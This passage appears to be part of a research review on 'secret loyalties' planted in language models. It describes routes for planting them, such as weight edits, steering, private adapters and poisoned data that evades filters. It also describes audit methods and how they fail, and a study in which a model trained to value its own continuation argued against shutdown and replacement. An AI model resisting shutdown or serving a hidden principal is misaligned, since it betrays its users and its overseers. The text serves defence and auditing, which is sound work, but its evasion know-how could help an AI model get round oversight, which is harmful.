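Some later training can strengthen an unwanted trait. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) takes adapters that already have a flaw and tests methods that fine-tune a model to be more consistent, using automatically generated labels. Two of the methods reduced emergent misalignment in about three-quarters of runs, but every method increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it. It is unknown whether such training would weaken or strengthen a loyalty, so a company that trains a model on labels derived from the model's own behaviour can't assume that the training will remove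 one.

### Does rarely showing a loyalty protect it?

A secret loyalty should stay hidden in most conversations. If Glass and colleagues are right, this should help it last, because training rarely pushes against a behaviour that rarely appears. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, since many of the edits disappeared after training on data unrelated to the edited facts.

These findings can both be right, because later training can weaken a change in two ways. Examples that contradict the behaviour push the weights in a definite direction. Unrelated examples shift the weights in ways that have no connection with the behaviour, but this can still damage it. Glass and colleagues' comparison concerns contradictory examples, while the fading of edited facts looks more like the effect of unrelated ones.

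Suppose unrelated training moves a stored value by 0.01 in a random direction at each step, while occasional examples that contradict the edit push the value by an average of 0.001 per step, always in the same direction. Random steps partly cancel, so after n steps the drift is about 0.01 × √n, while the push adds up to 0.001 × n. Both come to 0.1 after 100 steps, but after 10,000 steps the drift is about 1 and the push is 10. Over a long run, even rare contradictions could therefore matter more than drift. This calculation is idealised, because real drift isn't purely random and the push stops once the model no longer gets the contradicting examples wrong.

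How a loyalty is stored would affect whether it survives later training. Drift during that training can break an association that depends on one key in one layer, but it is less likely to break many overlapping associations at once. This may be why facts learned in pretraining last. A small adapter probably falls between these two cases, though differences in durability could also come from how much training each change received.

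Later training can also change a behaviour that is rarely triggered. The pirate examples never included the backdoor's trigger. The researchers suspect that the model learned to talk like a pirate everywhere, including after the trigger, where pirate talk replaced the hateful phrase. Training a model to give balanced answers about medicine might similarly make it more balanced about water treatment, even if no example covered that topic.

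A broad loyalty is harder to preserve through later training than a narrow one, as well as harder to conceal. If a model favours Norvane only when asked about water filters, later training will include few examples on that subject. But a model that also slants legal summaries, news reports and budgets will be trained on many examples of people doing those tasks fairly, and each could weaken the slant. The exception is a broad loyalty based on a central disposition that ordinary examples of good work don't change.

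### Would a loyal model have to resist its own correction?

The essay that gave the Kim Jong Un example argues that an attacker who instils a loyalty partway through training would also have to train the model to protect it, for instance by faking good behaviour when it suspects that someone is trying to train the loyalty out. Instilling the loyalty at the very end of training would avoid this problem, but companies keep updating their models, so the attacker can't count on any round of training being the last.

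A change doesn't seem to need the model's resistance to survive later training. The backdoor planted in pretraining data lasted through three further stages of training, and the brevity edit lasted in most models, although neither gave the model a reason to resist. The essay's argument is stronger when the loyalty is broad, because ordinary training is more likely to contradict it, and when a company trains specifically against favouritism.

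Whether a model could resist also depends on the type of training. Reinforcement learning acts only on answers the model itself produces. A model that gave impartial advice throughout training would score well, and the training might never penalise its habit of favouring Norvane elsewhere. Supervised fine-tuning uses answers already written by people or other models. It moves the weights towards those answers whatever the model would have said, so the model is far less able to protect that habit.

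In related work, Braun, Jang and colleagues trained models to avoid exploring useful answers during reinforcement learning, so that the training would not bring out dangerous biological abilities. De la Fuente and Conmy trained a small Qwen model to value its own continued operation, using single exchanges that gave its reasons. In longer conversations, the model then argued against being shut down or replaced. When a user asked it, in the role of a university help desk, only for a short note about an incident, it recommended keeping itself available during a move to a new system. Such arguments don't prevent anyone from changing the model's weights.

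To make the model resist later training, the attacker would also have to instil more than loyalty. The model would need to detect when it was being trained and identify which of its tendencies to hide. The tendency to resist would be in the same weights as the loyalty, so later training could wear it away too.

No experiment has tested these arguments on a loyalty. Lamerton and Roger's study ends before any later training, and nobody has compared how long the same loyalty lasts when it is put into a model by editing, by steering and by adapter training. Nor has anyone trained a model to defend a loyalty to a person or company and then tried to remove that loyalty. Measuring how fast a loyalty fades overall wouldn't be enough, because its parts might fade at different speeds. If later training first erased what the model had learned about when to hold back, the model would still be loyal to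 Norvane but much easier to catch.

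## Can auditors find the change in the weights or the behaviour?

The longer a loyalty lasts, the more chances auditors have to find it. How well they can search depends on what they have access to. A company that trains its own models can usually compare a suspect model with an earlier version it trusts. Someone who downloads a model may have only the suspect weights, and a customer who uses it over the internet can only talk to it.

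### Subtracting a trusted version

Subtracting the trusted weights from the suspect ones gives a difference, ΔW, for each matrix. If nobody trained the model in between, ΔW is zero except where someone tampered with it. Auditors can then apply singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into rank-one pieces and sorts them by strength:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one input direction, v, and produces output along one direction, u. Its strength is a number, σ, called a singular value.

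In the small ROME example, the original matrix was the identity and the edited one had rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). Their difference has rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), which is a single piece with strength 1.41. Its input direction is the edited key, (1, 0), and its output direction is that of (−1, 1), the change the edit makes. In a real ROME edit, the input direction is that of C⁻¹k. An auditor can estimate C from Wikipedia text, as the editor did, and multiply the input direction by C to get the direction of k. In principle, the auditor could then feed in the names of possible principals and see which one produces that key.

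Other methods leave traces too. Merging a rank-16 adapter changes each matrix by an amount with rank at most 16, apart from rounding errors. Embedded steering adds a·d·dᵀ·W, a rank-one change with the same output direction, d, in every matrix it changes. But developers also use adapters and steering for legitimate purposes, so auditors can tell from these traces how someone changed a model but not why. The behaviour may also have disappeared while the edit remains in the weights, as happened when refusals returned in Glass and colleagues' models.

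Legitimate training also changes the weights, which can hide an edit. Suppose it shifts every weight in a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix by about 0.001 at random. The strongest direction in that change would have a strength of about 2 × 0.001 × √4,096, or 0.13. An edit of strength 0.5 would still stand out, although it would make up less than 2% of the total squared change, but an edit of strength 0.05 would be hidden. Edits are harder to find after real training, because its changes aren't random and have strong directions of their own. Subtracting the trusted version's weights also can't reveal a loyalty that version already had.

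### Watching the changed directions

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) used these pieces to monitor models. They took the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices in every layer and recorded how closely the model's activations lined up with each direction during ordinary chats. They then flagged any text that produced alignment outside the recorded range.

| Suspect model | Target texts flagged | False alarms on ordinary chats |
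|---|---|---|
| Backdoors trained into adapters (five kinds) | 66.67% for one kind, 100% for the others | 0.20% to 0.42% |
| Backdoors trained into all weights (three kinds) | 93.33% to 100% | 0.56% to 0.60% |
| Backdoors from poisoned reinforcement learning | 99.81% | 0.70% |
| Trained to forget Harry Potter | 91.00% | 1.79% |
| Trained to forget dangerous biology and hacking | 36.21% | 0.74% |
| Trained to break down on harmful content | 95.42% | 0.90% |

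In the last three rows, the target texts were questions about the suppressed subject. These cases are closer to a loyalty than the backdoors are, because the condition concerns the text's meaning. Their detection rates also vary much more.

Zhong and Raghunathan think the 66.67% result was low because the trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appeared in the ordinary chats that set the range. They got a much better result with other trigger words. A broad loyalty would cause the same problem. People ask about tenders and environmental law every day, so the range would already include the model's behaviour when it favours Norvane, and the monitor would not flag it.

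The false-alarm rate falls as the monitor checks more chats. After n − 1 harmless chats, the next one has a 1/n chance of setting a new high for any one direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 monitored directions, so guaranteeing a rate below 1% takes about 256,000 chats. Even then, a service that handles a million chats could get up to 10,000 false alarms.

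An auditor can also read the chats at the extremes of each range, which is better suited to detecting a broad loyalty. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million chats through three ordinary commercial and research models and had another AI model describe what the most extreme ones had in common. Six directions in Qwen 2.5 7B concerned politics, including one for Chinese political essays, while OLMo 7B and Llama 3.1 8B had none. So the method can find a political emphasis even in a model that has had extensive legitimate training. But if a model were loyal to Norvane, the extreme chats might be a legal summary, a city budget and a news report, and the auditor would have to work out that Norvane stood to gain in all three.

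### What narrow training leaves in the activations

Auditors who have both the original and the fine-tuned model can compare their activations as well as their weights. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues ran original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in their activations over the first five tokens. They translated this difference into words and also used it to steer the fine-tuned model. The words and the steered answers often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the web texts were unrelated to it.

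The researchers gave these clues to an AI agent and asked it what each of 33 models had learned. Twenty of the models had learned false facts, six were emergently misaligned, six had learned to conceal a secret word, and one had learned a preference for cats. With the clues and five questions, the agent identified the broad subject for 91% of the models and gave a detailed, largely correct description for 30%. The best agent without the clues reached 39% and 1%, although it could ask 50 questions.

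The cat model is the most relevant to loyalty because it learned its preference from lists of numbers with no mention of cats. A person screening that training data would have found nothing, yet the activation difference translated into "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". This was only one model with a crude preference. For a model trained to favour Norvane, the gap between 91% and 30% could mean that an auditor learns the training was about water treatment but not whom it was meant to help.

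The trusted version doesn't have to be recent. In tests with five false facts, the agent did about as well when it compared the fine-tuned chat model with the version from before any chat training.

Minder and colleagues think the traces appear because every training example shares a theme, so representing that theme all the time helps the model. Varied training weakens the traces. When the researchers mixed documents about false facts with an equal amount of ordinary web text, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5, the score for finding the right subject. General chat training left little or no trace. Slocum and colleagues used the same equal mix when they implanted deep beliefs in Llama 3.3 70B, so this test might miss those beliefs. A broad loyalty would probably also need varied examples, so the 91% figure is a poor guide to how often auditors would find one.

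### Finding edits without a trusted version

Some edits are strong enough to find in the suspect weights alone. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a model to identify the new answer an edit had inserted, using only the edited matrix. They trained it on 600 matrices, each with one edit, and tested it on others. For ROME edits, it identified the right answer 99.4% of the time in GPT2-XL and 91.2% in Qwen2.5 7B. For kinds of fact absent from its training data, its accuracy on Qwen2.5 was 87.5%.

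If someone had edited a model to call Norvane the safest pump supplier, recovering the inserted answer, "Norvane", would give the auditor the principal's name even if they hadn't suspected the company. The classifiers in *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) only predict whether a particular fact has been changed, so the auditor must already know which facts to check.

Youssef and colleagues also reversed edits by deleting the strongest pieces of the edited matrix itself. This works because a ROME edit is large compared with the matrix's existing contents. At best, the method restored the original answer for 94.5% of edits in GPT2-XL, about 80% in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, and 63% in Qwen2.5. In Llama 3, the edit was spread over several of the strongest pieces. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) addresses how to reverse chosen edits while keeping the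 others.

Telling whether a matrix contains any edit is less certain. When Youssef and colleagues deleted up to 15 pieces of a matrix, edited versions of Llama 3 gave an average of 1.84 different continuations of a text, compared with 1.36 for unedited weights. These averages don't show how often an auditor would mistake an unedited model for an edited one.

### Screening adapters

An adapter in a separate file is already a weight difference, so an auditor can analyse it without a trusted version of the model. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) described each adapter by 20 numbers: five statistics for each of four attention matrices in one layer, such as the size of the change and the share of it in the strongest component. For each of three model families, they trained a simple classifier on 400 clean and 100 backdoored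 adapters. None of the classifiers made a mistake when tested on 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters.

Even with no errors on 50 clean adapters, the false-alarm rate for a family could still be as high as 6%, so 600 adapters would be wrongly flagged in a collection of 10,000 clean ones. The backdoors were also simple. A rare token or the phrase "Important update:" made the model output the word "HACKED".

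*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also separated clean and backdoored adapters perfectly, using only simple measures of the size of the change. In Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' adapters, however, overall size alone ranked a backdoored adapter on the correct side of a clean one only 57% to 61% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Each detector may therefore have learned how one research team trained its backdoors. Neither study tested an adapter that makes a model loyal to someone, which might look more like an adapter for an ordinary character than like one that links a token to a word. An attacker who knows which tests auditors use may also train a model to pass them.

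### Searching for a hidden trigger

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that looks for backdoors in a model's weights without needing a trusted version of the model or any knowledge of the trigger (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, *The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026). The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue the text under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often recite the examples that trained the backdoor. The scanner then tests each phrase that keeps recurring in this text as a possible trigger.

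When a prompt contains a real trigger, the other tokens tend to attend little to it, and the output tends to be more predictable and sharply different from the output without the trigger. The scanner doesn't need to find the exact phrase, because part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, including some trained with adapters, and reports a low false-alarm rate. It says the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, may miss other kinds of backdoor, and should be one defence among several. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner rebuilt a working trigger in most but not all of six models with backdoors that produce varied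 insecure code.

The scanner is poorly suited to most of the changes an attacker could make directly. A ROME edit or a steering direction computed from averages involves no training on poisoned examples, so the model has none to reproduce. An adapter does learn from examples, but the examples used to train a loyalty may have no phrase in common.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's starting assumption on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only 1 of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor. The test used short texts and a single sampling setting, so it doesn't show that the full scanner would fail. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover meaning-based triggers when the auditor already knows the bad behaviour, and succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

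### Which tools help an auditor most?

The studies above each test one tool, mostly on models that suit it. To compare tools on the same models, Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigate each AuditBench model 16 times with each tool. The agent ended each run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
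|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Summaries of Petri's audits | 30.9% |
| Many openings written for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Many requests for the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The last three tools worked well because a second AI model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time. When the agent had to write its own inputs, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Tools that read the model's activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models but reduced it slightly on the hardest ones.

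This seems to conflict with Minder and colleagues' results, in which access to activations more than doubled the agent's success. The results may differ because Minder and colleagues used a trusted version of the model for comparison, while none of the tools in AuditBench compared the suspect model with the original Llama. The AuditBench agent therefore had to pick out the hidden behaviour from everything else the model represents.

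How the researchers had trained a model mattered as much as the auditing tool. Average success was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour, and 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and then been trained more strongly against confessing. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

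In one behaviour that resembles loyalty to an organisation's staff, the model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this in ordinary chat, and the activation tools didn't help. But when the model had to write users' messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent followed up on this and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs with one version of the model and 14 of 16 with another. A model can therefore reveal a condition based on who the user is in the same way that it can reveal a trigger phrase.

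These results are a limited guide to real audits. Every model in the benchmark has a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that has none. The researchers also tuned their tools on some of the models that favour Russia, so the tools may do better at finding that loyalty than they would at finding a new one.

### Is a broad loyalty easier to find?

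A broad loyalty affects behaviour more often than a narrow one but has no fixed trigger to recover, so auditors would have to test for likely principals one by one. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that each of these tests takes a lot of work. Checking a suspected trigger takes one run of the model, but checking a suspected principal requires testing a range of situations and distinguishing favouritism from chance.

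A calculation shows how much breadth matters. Suppose an auditor asks a model to choose between two equally good suppliers, one of them called Norvane, and swaps the names at random. An impartial model should choose Norvane half the time. If a loyal model chose it 60% of the time, about 200 comparisons would usually be enough to detect the bias at the common 5% significance level. Testing 1,000 possible beneficiaries at that level would wrongly implicate about 50, so the auditor would need a stricter threshold and about 600 comparisons for each. An automated audit could run all 600,000.

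But a rare loyalty is much harder to find by testing names alone. If the loyalty affected only one comparison in 100, the average bias would shrink from 10 percentage points to 0.1, and the auditor would need about 6 million comparisons per candidate. When Lamerton and Roger audited the politician loyalty through conversation alone, Petri's results did not meaningfully separate the true politician from four others unless Petri was also given the activating situation.

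*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* suggests that auditors with access to the weights check whether a model processes actions that help a principal differently from actions that harm the principal, or whether it gives noticeable probability to helping the principal even when it does something else. Finding a representation of the principal wouldn't show loyalty, because every large model represents well-known politicians.

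Some evidence suggests that activations can reveal hidden behaviour even when the trigger is unknown. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites simple probes that detected when sleeper agents were about to misbehave, scoring above 99% where guessing would score 50%. The probes worked even when researchers built them from generic contrasts unrelated to the trigger. However, when Zhong and Raghunathan tried similar generic probes on a poisoned model, the probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones better than they separated requests with the trigger from those without it. Loyalty to Norvane may also be harder to detect, because giving its side of an argument two extra sentences departs much less from normal behaviour than writing insecure code does.

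Testing candidate principals works only if the real one is on the list. Auditors would probably start with governments, AI companies and prominent politicians, and few would think of a maker of water-treatment equipment like Norvane. A city that uses the model to assess tenders could add its own bidders, which would put Norvane on a list of perhaps ten names.

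## Could an attacker do without poisoned training data?

An attacker who can write to a model's weights doesn't have to touch the developer's training data, so finding nothing suspicious in that data doesn't rule out tampering. Locate-and-edit methods and embedded steering need almost no examples, though neither has produced a loyalty. Adapters have produced narrow loyalties, but they need thousands of examples, which an attacker can keep on a private machine, outside the developer's records.

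### What each route needs

A ROME edit needs one sentence about Norvane and a sample of ordinary text that anyone can download. Steering needs a little more data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for fondness towards a chosen subject from pairs of answers that Gemma 3 4B gave to 500 prompts. This was enough to bias the model, but the steered model expressed its fondness openly in answers to general requests.

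An adapter has to learn when to act as well as whom to favour. The AuditBench models that favour Russia learned from as few as 6,000 conversations, and Lamerton and Roger used 60,237. The table compares these routes with two ways of poisoning a developer's data:

| Route | Examples used | Access needed | Breadth shown | Persistence shown | Trace left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing facts | One sentence per fact | Write access to the weights | Separate facts, with some spread between moral choices | Later training removed about a third of the effect on average | A strong, simple weight difference, and sometimes the inserted answer |
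| Embedded steering | Hundreds of contrasting prompts | Write access to the weights | General traits such as brevity | After supervised fine-tuning, a refusal edit lost 69% of its effect and a brevity edit 27% | The same output direction in every changed matrix |
| Adapter trained privately | About 6,000 to 60,000 conversations | A copy of the weights, then write access | One politician in a set situation, or Russia across policy discussions | Untested for loyalties; adapter backdoors were easier to remove than fully trained ones | A low-rank weight difference, but no data in the developer's records |
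| Poisoned fine-tuning data | 5,000 to 52,000 examples for a fondness | An insider or a data supplier | Fondness for a named subject | Untested for a fondness | Examples that can look harmless |
| Poisoned public text | 250 documents for a backdoor, unknown for a loyalty | None | Fixed triggers | One backdoor survived three later stages of training | Documents in the training set |

The example counts are what researchers happened to use. None of these experiments looked for the smallest dataset that produces a loyalty.

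### What write access costs

*Model Manipulation*, a short guide from the American research organisation RAND, lists ways an attacker could get to the weights. The attacker could compromise a component the developer gets from a supplier, work for the developer, steal credentials, or tamper with the files while the developer packages the model. RAND rates the difficulty of such attacks as moderate and the consequences as high. It says they have become easier because many models now come from public repositories, where users often can't verify who made a model or what it was made from.

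If a model's weights are open, an attacker can edit them without breaking in anywhere. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues counted over 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed the direction for refusal. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have been downloaded millions of times. An attacker could publish a loyal model among them, but it would reach only the people who chose to download it.

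Reaching the users of a company's own closed model is harder. To train an adapter privately, the attacker first needs a copy of the weights. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes at 16 bits each, and copying that much data out of a company may trigger security alerts. Training the adapter on the company's own machines avoids the copying but leaves a record of the job. An edit takes much less computation, but the attacker still has to run the model and write to the weights file.

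The attacker also has to choose when to act. A change made before the remaining training may fade, while one made afterwards has to get past the company's release checks. The attacker is safest swapping in the altered model after the audits, because it is then never audited. In Forethought's note on data poisoning, Davidson calls this kind of swap, which requires no poisoned data, probably the easiest path to a secretly loyal model wherever a company doesn't reliably prevent it. In January 2026, he suspected that frontier companies did not yet prevent it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

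Tampering with a model leaves traces that a training accident doesn't. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* lists logs, weight differences and the history of changes to the company's code. The essay that gave the Kim Jong Un example adds chat logs, because its author expects attackers to give the technical work to an automated AI researcher, which they would have to instruct. An employee who leaves such traces risks losing their career and going to prison, so a good chance of detection could deter them. But an attacker who works on private hardware with an open model leaves the company no chat logs, and can keep adjusting the model until it passes known auditing methods.

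In *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting models from tampering, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) give direct changes to the weights lower priority than poisoned data because they consider them fairly easy to detect. Their examples are setting weights to zero and adding random noise. Zeroed weights are easy to see, and noise raises the model's prediction error, which developers record throughout training. A targeted edit leaves neither of these signs. The moral edits by Huang, Tan and colleagues hardly changed Llama 3's scores on general tests, so a developer who watched only the error would probably miss them. Banerjee and Aarne are more concerned that someone could replace the whole model with one trained elsewhere, and merging an adapter into a model is effectively the same as replacing it.

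### Poisoning the data from outside

An attacker can poison public text without access to the company. Banerjee and Aarne recount that in 2025, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1 model on those repositories, and the text later let users get past the model's safeguards. But an attacker can't control whether the developer collects the text or filters it out. Data for the later stages of training is mostly private, so poisoning it usually takes an insider. User feedback is an exception, because a group of users could give high ratings to the answers they want a model to learn.

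Developers can screen their data, but Draganov and colleagues showed how much can get through. They gave a "teacher" model a hidden instruction to love the United Kingdom (or Catholicism, Stalin or Ronald Reagan) and a visible request to be concise, then had it answer up to 52,000 general prompts. They deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 telltale patterns or that another AI model rated as even slightly favourable to the subject. The remaining answers looked like training in brevity, such as "A software intermediary" in reply to a question about what an API is.

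They trained other models on these answers and asked each one 50 questions about its favourite things. GPT-4.1 named the UK in 50% of its answers after training on the pro-UK set, while models trained on clean answers almost never named the target. A judge given the exact details of the attack flagged only 5.8% of the set, and the rate was 56% after they removed the flagged examples. When another model paraphrased every answer, the rate was 44%. None of the 11 defences stopped the attack consistently, though some weakened it. For example, paraphrasing cut GPT-4.1 Mini's preference for Reagan from 78% to 24%.

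Nobody knows which features of the text carry the preference. Draganov and colleagues suggest that during pretraining, models pick up common associations between subtle wording and particular subjects. This would explain why the preference passed between unrelated models, and why it passed more easily through open-ended prompts, which give the teacher more freedom in what it writes.

The preference was easier to find in the finished model than in the data. When auditors asked direct questions, a judge noticed something odd in every evaluation of the pro-Reagan models, compared with 30% of evaluations of a clean model. Direct questions were much less effective on a version that favoured Catholicism only when the prompt mentioned Reagan.

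Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, asked a Claude model to write training examples that would misalign a small research model without alerting a screening monitor much like Anthropic's own. Claude could test its examples on the monitor without limit, and it eventually succeeded, mostly by putting the bad behaviour into fiction and role-play. An outsider couldn't test data on the monitor this way, and the resulting misbehaviour didn't benefit anyone in particular. But someone who wanted a model to favour Norvane could also use stories, perhaps about an engineer who quietly steers contracts to an old employer.

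An attacker might also target the monitor. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor in a safety classifier. It also warns that poisoned data split between early and late training can look harmless at each stage.

### Does a loyalty need more data than a backdoor?

These results concern preferences and general misconduct. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that a broad loyalty would take more poisoned data than a backdoor, because the model has to learn whose interests to serve and how to serve them in new situations. Kwon cites Souly and colleagues (2025), who found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, however much clean text surrounded them. If a loyalty needs far more, filters have more chances to catch the poisoned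 data, and a small amount of suspicious data is less worrying. Kwon considers this argument stronger than the claim that each poisoned example would look more suspicious.

Banerjee and Aarne put the 250 documents at about 287,000 tokens. If a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned text, the attacker has to plant 1,000 times as much, or 287 million tokens, which is 0.0003% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens. If a loyalty takes 60,000 conversations of 500 tokens each, the attacker would have to plant 30 billion tokens with the same filter, or 0.03% of the set, which would be much harder to do unnoticed.

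The share of poisoned data may matter as well as the amount. In Phantom Transfer, 2,000 poisoned examples among 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 among 6,000, so an attacker would need more poison for a larger dataset. The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger trained into models appeared even when poisoned conversations made up only 3% of the data. But those conversations were obvious, and the models processed about 48,000 of them whatever their share of the data. An attacker may therefore have to choose between disguised examples, which must make up a large share of the dataset, and obvious ones, which screening can catch.

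None of this protects a model from someone who trains an adapter privately. They can use as many examples as the loyalty requires, make them as explicit as necessary, and include all the counterexamples that teach restraint. If Kwon is right about the amount of data needed, attackers have more reason to swap the weights and less reason to poison the training data.

### Does the attacker face an alignment problem?

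An attacker needs the model to adopt one particular goal, as do developers who want a model to be honest and helpful. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* argues that if giving a model an exact goal proves very hard, this will stop many deliberate loyalties but won't prevent accidental misalignment. Attacker and defender could then both lose, because the attacker might hand power to a model that seems loyal but has a different hidden goal.

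The argument is weaker for narrow loyalties. An attacker can test a narrow preference for Norvane directly by running the model on thousands of tenders. Spillover to other beneficiaries is also a smaller obstacle, since counterexamples prevented most of it in Lamerton and Roger's models.

Someone trying to create a broad loyalty can't test every situation in which the model will use its own judgement, and good behaviour in tests doesn't show why the model behaved well. How much this matters also depends on the method. Someone training privately can examine the result, discard it and start again, while someone who poisons public text sees the result only after the company has trained and released the model. Edits and steering are quick to retry, but they offer little control over what else changes.

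The difficulty of alignment makes a working broad loyalty less likely, but it may not discourage attackers from trying to create one. The same essay on intentional loyalties suggests that many attackers would accept a 90% risk of AI takeover for a 10% chance of a loyal superintelligence. An attacker who only wanted to sell more pumps would be risking much less.

### What a record of the training data can show

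Records of training data help auditors. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, four teams investigated a model without knowing its hidden objective or how it had been trained. Three found the objective, partly by searching the training data. If a developer had unknowingly trained on thousands of conversations that favour Norvane, a search for company names could reveal the pattern even if each conversation looked like ordinary advice.

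Reading the training text may not be enough to find which examples cause a behavior. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted habits that a version of Google's Gemini had picked up in supervised fine-tuning, such as confusion about dates. For some habits, they found small sets of prompts where replacing the answers with another model's removed the habit, but deleting the prompts and answers did not. They still don't know which examples are responsible.

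A useful record would therefore include which model wrote each answer and what instructions it was given. In Phantom Transfer, the evidence of the attack was the instruction to love the United Kingdom, which appears nowhere in the finished dataset. Such a record would have exposed the attack at once, but only if it were honest and complete.

Davidson lists as an open question whether an attacker could combine the two routes. The attacker would privately train a loyal copy of the model, work out how its weights differ from the original's, and search for innocent-looking data that would change the original's weights in the same way. If this worked, the developer's records would be complete but contain nothing suspicious.

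Even a full and harmless dataset doesn't prove that the released weights came from it. Someone could have merged a Norvane adapter on the last day without changing the published list of data. This is why Davidson's preferred plan combines a tamper-proof record of all training data with audits of the finished model and measures that stop anyone from swapping it.

### Checks on the weights themselves

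The simplest check uses a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, however little it affects the model's behaviour. A developer can sign the hash of the model it has audited and regularly confirm that the model serving customers has the same hash. This would catch any edit, steering change or merged adapter added to the file after signing. The check also has to cover separate adapters, steering vectors and system prompts, because an attacker could use one of these to make the model loyal without changing the main file.

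A signature doesn't show that the model was clean when the developer signed it. During training, the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne suggest recording the weights, data, settings and random seeds at each step, but expect this to require too much storage. For a model with a trillion weights, 100,000 snapshots of the weights alone would take up about 200,000 terabytes.

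A less demanding approach would be to sign a checkpoint at intervals and have auditors rerun some of the training in between. Each stretch would have to start from the signed checkpoint that ended the previous one, so an attacker could only hide a change inside a stretch. Rerunning that stretch from the recorded data should produce a checkpoint without the attacker's change, which wouldn't match the signed one. If someone tampered with 1 of 1,000 stretches, rerunning 50 at random would find it 5% of the time. If the attacker spread the change over 100 stretches to make it less conspicuous, the same 50 reruns would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. Auditors could improve their odds of catching a single edit by first looking for stretches with an unusually strong rank-one change.

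Auditing a model by rerunning its training has two weaknesses. Training on many processors rarely produces exactly the same numbers twice, so auditors have to tolerate small differences, which could conceal a small edit to the weights. Banerjee and Aarne therefore call for research on making training exactly reproducible. A rerun also reproduces any poison in the recorded data, so it can confirm where the weights came from but not that the data was safe.

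Developers also make legitimate changes by the same methods an attacker would use, such as merging an adapter to improve a model's tone. For these changes, Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people approve each release and that logs record who approved it, how it was tested and how the model should behave. Auditors can then look for weight changes that have no entry in the log. Senior executives are a particular risk because they can often override such controls and explain away unusual access. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends strict controls on all staff access to the training pipeline, including access by executives.

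People who download modified models can't rely on most of these checks. A signature on an abliterated model proves only who published it, and its hash will differ from the original's because the weights were changed on purpose. Users can subtract the original weights and check whether the difference contains anything besides the removal of refusals, but few uploaders provide a record that would explain any other changes.
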